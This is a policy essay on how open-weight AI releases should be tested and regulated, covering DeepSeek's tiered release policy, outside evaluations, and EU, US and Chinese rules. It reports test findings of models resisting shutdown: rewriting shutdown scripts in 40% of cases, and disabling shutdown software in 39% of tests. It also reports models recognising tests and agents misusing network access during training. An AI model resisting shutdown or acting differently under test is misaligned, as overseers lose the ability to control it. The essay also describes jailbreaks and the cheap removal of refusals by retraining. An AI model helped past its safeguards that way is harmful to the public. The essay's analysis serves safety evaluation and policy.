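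Time may be the scarcest resource. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that Anthropic now releases models every month or two and gives outside testers only days. The 2025 laboratory trial needed eight weeks of sessions before anyone could analyse the results. Haste also affects the developer's own evidence. Anthropic admits that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the systems that tested it. Anthropic thought the risk was small for that model, but warned that staff might increasingly accept code changes they don't fully understand.

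The review period should therefore start when the reviewers have the weights, tools and computing power they need, and it should get longer if they find a serious problem. This is inconvenient for a developer that has already set a launch date, but the reviewers' findings can't affect the release decision once the weights are public.

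## What developers and governments require today

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, which had built its reputation on giving models away, published a summary of a policy under which it may keep the weights of its strongest models private. The policy covers many of the questions a safety case has to answer, and DeepSeek's answers show how much a developer still decides for itself.

### DeepSeek's three levels

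The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and places it at one of three levels. The table combines the accounts from 刘 and the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety tests |
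| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines, applies strict safeguards, tests the model without guardrails and considers a staged release; its ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | The analysis must also show an adequate safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and DeepSeek must document it |

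A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* that the red lines are based on expert judgement where there is no settled consensus, and that DeepSeek expects to revise them.

DeepSeek assesses hosted releases and weight releases separately. Before publishing any model, it tests the model without the filters used in its online service.

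Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much guardrails can change test results. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to stay running in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Jailbreaks adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. A developer that tested only its online service would miss most of these results.

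One weakness of the levels is that they depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the best hosted model solves 75. A new DeepSeek model that solves 65 is at L2. If Moonshot then publishes a model that solves 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis, although it is just as dangerous as before.

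The same thing can happen at the top. A DeepSeek model that solves 76 tasks is at L3, but drops to L2 once another company launches a hosted model that solves 80. Criminals may be unable to bypass the hosted model's safeguards, so its launch does little to reduce the harm DeepSeek's weights would add. DeepSeek could therefore get easier conditions just by waiting a few months.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight models in all the areas it tested, which would put the model at L1 throughout. L1 means that a model adds little to what people can already download, which is a marginal-risk argument. A model at L1 can still be harmful. Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro 0813 can help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and that it beats human baselines on some biology tests.

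### What the policy lacks as a safety case

The rule for L3 comes closest to a safety case. DeepSeek must show that the risk is acceptable before it publishes the weights, and an inconclusive analysis counts against release. A named body can also refuse release.

According to 刘, DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary. The policy apparently lets the committee decide when they are needed. Employees can catch many mistakes, but they work for a company that wants to release its models.

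DeepSeek also documents the safety margin only internally, so outsiders can't tell whether it is 2 points or 20, or whether it allows for attackers better than the testers. METR raised a similar problem with OpenAI, which wouldn't disclose the thresholds it used for gpt-oss.

DeepSeek's tests may also miss what an attacker could do with the weights. Turning off an online service's filters doesn't remove the model's own trained refusals, which an attacker can also remove. Neither 刘 nor IT之家 describes DeepSeek retraining its models to measure how dangerous an attacker could make them. If DeepSeek tests only the unmodified weights, it could rate a model well below the red line because the model refused to answer.

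DeepSeek has started to use outside testers, though. It paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, on terms that protected the result because the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings. But the model came out in August and the report in late November, so the findings couldn't have affected the release. Concordia AI also used black-box testing (sending requests to the model and reading the answers), which can't show what retraining would do.

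Concordia AI isn't fully independent of the developers it reviews. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei. Concordia also wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models it compared with DeepSeek's. These ties don't suggest that the results are wrong, but a regulator would want reviewers whose income depends less on the companies they review.

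Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October without money or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A person who downloads the weights can leave out that instruction, so the higher figure matters more for an open release. Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise a test, so neither figure reliably estimates how the models behave in ordinary use.

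DeepSeek has nevertheless changed a lot in a short time. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported, from a single unnamed source, that the company was privately testing for severe risks. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign of safety testing before release.

刘 questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* explains that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't profitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. An ethics committee that blocked a release could put the company's next funding round at risk.

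### Other developers

To test gpt-oss before its open release, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible and allowed limited outside review. This is the highest standard of testing for an open release so far, but OpenAI applied it to only one release, and RAND's survey suggests that few rivals have done the same.

Meta's February 2025 policy was unusual in being written with open releases in mind. Meta said it wouldn't release a model that reached its "high" risk level and would stop developing one that reached "critical". A model was critical only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the listed catastrophes. Like DeepSeek's levels, this test is relative, so a model becomes less likely to count as critical as other companies publish stronger ones.

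Among Chinese developers, Tencent timed its outside assessment best. Báo Mới reports that in November 2026 Tencent had two outside companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, assess its Hy4 model before it published the weights, when the results could still change the decision to release them.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring are part of a hosted service, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop rejecting malicious tasks. The delay may have given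 defenders some time, but the safeguards Z.ai described would do little to stop a skilled attacker.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for building web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A model this capable needs a serious assessment before release, even though skill at building web pages is little evidence of skill at hacking or biology. Faisal reports that Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced measures against misuse. For an open release, such measures need to keep working after somebody downloads the model.

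The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies on their overall safety practices. Anthropic came first, and OpenAI led on risk assessment because it used more kinds of tests and more outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral all failed, with Mistral last. The index doesn't measure how safe a company's open models are, and a company can do well on it partly by publishing more. But a reviewer needs published evidence, so a low transparency grade is itself a problem.

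Chinese developers have disclosed particularly little. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many withhold details of their safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. Some of their technical papers describe AI agents misusing network access or crashing internal systems during training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosure of how it acquired its training data, even though the company had said it used public web pages and licensed material. A description that vague wouldn't help a reviewer check whether a developer had filtered out dangerous biology data.

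### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements that apply to open weights. It exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some duties, such as preparing certain technical documents. These exemptions don't apply if the model has "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is among the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are public.

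The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common estimate for a language model is

training calculations = 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Suppose a model uses 40 billion weights per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, roughly a third of the threshold. If the model used twice as many weights per token and twice as much data, training would take 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the presumption would apply.

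Efficient training therefore lets a capable model stay below the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the resulting dilemma in 2025. Raising the threshold would cover fewer models and suit the EU's wish to cut regulation, while lowering it would reflect DeepSeek's success in doing more with less computing. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the problem worse. Dario Amodei writes in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but it first has to notice the model, and by then people may have downloaded it.

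The Act handles modified models in a similar way. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals and most specialist retraining take a tiny fraction of that. The biology start-up in METR's example, which retrains a model and publishes the result, would probably fall outside the rules. The original developer has to anticipate such versions, because nobody else has a duty to test them.

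A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers nearly the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy, with nuclear and radiological weapons added. Several of its requirements match steps in a safety case:

- **Risk acceptance.** The developer defines levels of risk in advance, explains which are unacceptable and releases the model only if the risks are acceptable.
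- **Safety margins.** The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the tests, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that work less well than expected.
- **Elicitation.** Testers must try at least as hard as realistic misusers would to get the most out of the model.
- **Safeguards.** These must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and the developer must take into account how it will release the model.
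- **Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators test the model unless it is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

The developer then writes a report to the EU's AI Office that justifies its decision, gives the margins and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For open weights, those conditions could include a cheap new method of retraining or the publication of a dataset that the developer had filtered out. Such a report is very close to a safety case that lists its main defeaters.

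Applied strictly, these requirements would make a frontier open-weight release hard to justify. Testers must retrain the model if realistic misusers could, and a safeguard that misusers can remove for $200 can't count as reducing the estimated risk. The Code applies the same standard to open and closed models, but open-weight models have more trouble meeting it because anyone can change them.

The Code leaves the numbers to the developer, and much depends on them. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the Code, has placeholder sections for an imaginary company to complete. Two companies could complete them very differently and both claim to follow the Code.

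The EU AI Act does not require developers to get approval before publishing a model. The Commission can ask for information, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act as adopted, the power to impose these fines began in August 2026. A fine may make a company more careful with later releases, but a recall does little about weights that thousands of people have already copied. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

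### The United States

The main American requirements come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

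California requires a developer to explain its approach and can penalise it for breaking its own framework. But the state doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company could publish a weak framework, follow it and release a dangerous model without breaking this part of the law. Smaller open-weight developers may also fall below the law's revenue threshold, although their models could be just as dangerous. In December 2025, Congress left a provision to override state AI laws out of its annual defence bill, Transformer reported.

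The US federal government relies on a voluntary review. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's framework examined some closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently didn't yet cover open ones. If that is still so, the review omits the models that developers can't patch or withdraw after release. A practical explanation is that the strongest American models are hosted and, at the time, were better at hacking than any open-weight model, but the omission becomes harder to defend as open-weight models catch up.

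### China

China's government has supported open weights but has also begun to worry about them. At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged people to encourage open source and warned about how AI was advancing, according to The Wire China. Earlier that month, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought tighter rules might be close because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support for open weights might not last.

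In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but wasn't doing so. Export controls could be a powerful way to cut it off. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so a government that wanted to stop their export would have to stop their publication. But a rule meant to keep valuable technology at home might block a harmless model with commercial value and allow a dangerous one that rivals have already matched.

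In November the Chinese government warned that advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and could threaten humanity's survival, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). That is a stronger official statement about loss of control than most governments have made. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company also helped draft a Chinese technical standard for generative AI safety, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. Companies that help write a standard usually know how to meet it, but they can also try to keep it undemanding.

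Colville explains that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal disclosure rule either. Z.ai at first kept a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. Chinese officials may therefore know much more about a model's hacking ability than the foreign companies that run it.

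### Which rules people want

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter don't want governments to ban open-weight models. Amodei, who is often treated as their opponent, also rejects a ban in his reply. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

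Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. These two measures would slow Chinese developers whether or not they released their weights, and would help Anthropic commercially. A person can accept the testing proposal without accepting the other two.

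"The same tests for open and closed models" could mean several things, and the choice among them may matter more than whether the tests are mandatory. Suppose an open-weight model and a hosted model are equally capable, and the limit is 50 useful answers to 100 dangerous requests. As released, each model gives 5. With its refusals removed, each would give 70. Attackers who work hard to get around the hosted model's filters get 20.

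| What the regulator tests | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Each model as released, without serious attacks | 5: passes | 5: passes |
| Each model with its safeguards removed | 70: fails | 70: fails |
| What a determined attacker could get from each | 20: passes | 70: fails |

The first rule leaves out the main danger of open weights. The second would penalize a hosted model for something people could do only if someone stole its weights. The third is the fairest because it applies one limit to the help people can actually get from a model. It would also lead regulators to reject some open models while allowing equally capable hosted ones, which the signatories might regard as a disguised restriction on open weights. Amodei says that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, but that requires choosing a test first.

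Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, argues in a memo that real security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, and that a few people shouldn't control frontier AI (reported in Business Standard, *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*). Concentrated power is a serious risk that a safety case would miss if it covered only attacks by individuals and gangs. But Tang's argument supports broad access and oversight, which don't always require letting people copy the weights. Z.ai itself delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

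Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. This rule would restrict only models with dangerous capabilities, so most open models would be unaffected. Applying it would require deciding when a capability counts as dangerous, and developers still disagree about the thresholds and tests for that.

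Özcan and colleagues propose making the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. A developer that couldn't justify publishing the weights could still give researchers or vetted companies more access than an ordinary hosted service does, so a failed safety case would no longer mean that outsiders get nothing. The proposal also gives regulators more decisions to make, since each level of access needs its own evidence and someone has to check that vetted users don't leak the weights.

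### Rules at the border

A common objection to all these rules is that weights published in one country are available everywhere. If Europe and the United States both required a safety case and China didn't, a criminal in Europe could still download a Chinese model, and the rules would mainly burden the developers who obey them.

Privacy regulators have already tried to enforce European law against DeepSeek. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) concludes that enforcement abroad has structural limits when a company doesn't prioritize market access. European privacy law requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, which the report describes as useful because it gives regulators somebody to deal with. The AI Act has a similar rule, and open-source developers aren't exempt if their models have systemic risk. However, a company that ignores the Act altogether can also ignore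 the requirement to appoint a representative.

Regulators can turn to intermediaries instead. Berlin's data protection authority sent notices about DeepSeek to Apple and Google under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets people notify a platform about illegal content. *DeepSeek One Year Later* describes this approach as promising and risky. Regulators could send similar notices to websites that host model weights. App stores are better targets because most phone users get their apps from one of two companies, whereas people can copy model weights to another site or send them to each other directly.

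Intermediaries still matter because so many people use them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in the week after its release through OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, according to Fangcun AI. Requiring such platforms to filter dangerous requests would cover a large amount of ordinary use, including careless misuse by people who can't run a large model themselves, but serious attackers would avoid the filters by running their own copies. A developer can cite platform rules in a safety case as protection against unskilled users, provided the platforms enforce them.

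Market access gives governments some influence over developers who want foreign customers or investors. Z.ai, for example, has announced a $4 billion share sale in Hong Kong. A stock exchange or a large customer could ask to see a safety case before approving a listing or a purchase, and an unprofitable company would find it hard to refuse. This pressure works before release, when it is needed, but not on a developer backed by a rich parent company or a government, or on an anonymous group that publishes a modified model.

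Governments can also restrict access to chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing supply from remote access to chips abroad and a further fifth from smuggled chips, Hindustan Times reports. New American controls are likely to hurt smaller companies most, including several of the main open-weight developers. The controls might delay the next dangerous model, but they don't affect weights already public. They could also make a struggling company more eager to release whatever it has.

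International agreement would address the problem most directly, because each government can stop its own developers before they publish. Amodei thinks testing has to be global to work, and that China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since a pandemic would harm it too. Progress so far is modest. Before the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would share methods for evaluating advanced models. According to dnoticias.pt, neither government mentioned this in its statement after the summit.

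Sharing test methods would be useful even without a treaty. If American and Chinese testers measured the same abilities in the same way, a reviewer in Brussels could interpret a safety case written in Beijing. China and Europe already have some links. For example, the European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

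An agreement on open weights would also be easier to check than many arms-control agreements, at least after a release. Any government could download a published model, retrain it and see whether the other side had been honest in its safety case. A developer caught understating its model's abilities would find it harder to get its next safety case accepted. But this check would come too late to stop the release of a model that failed it, so the agreement would also need to give foreign reviewers some access before publication. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to grant that access easily for a model it regards as a strategic asset.
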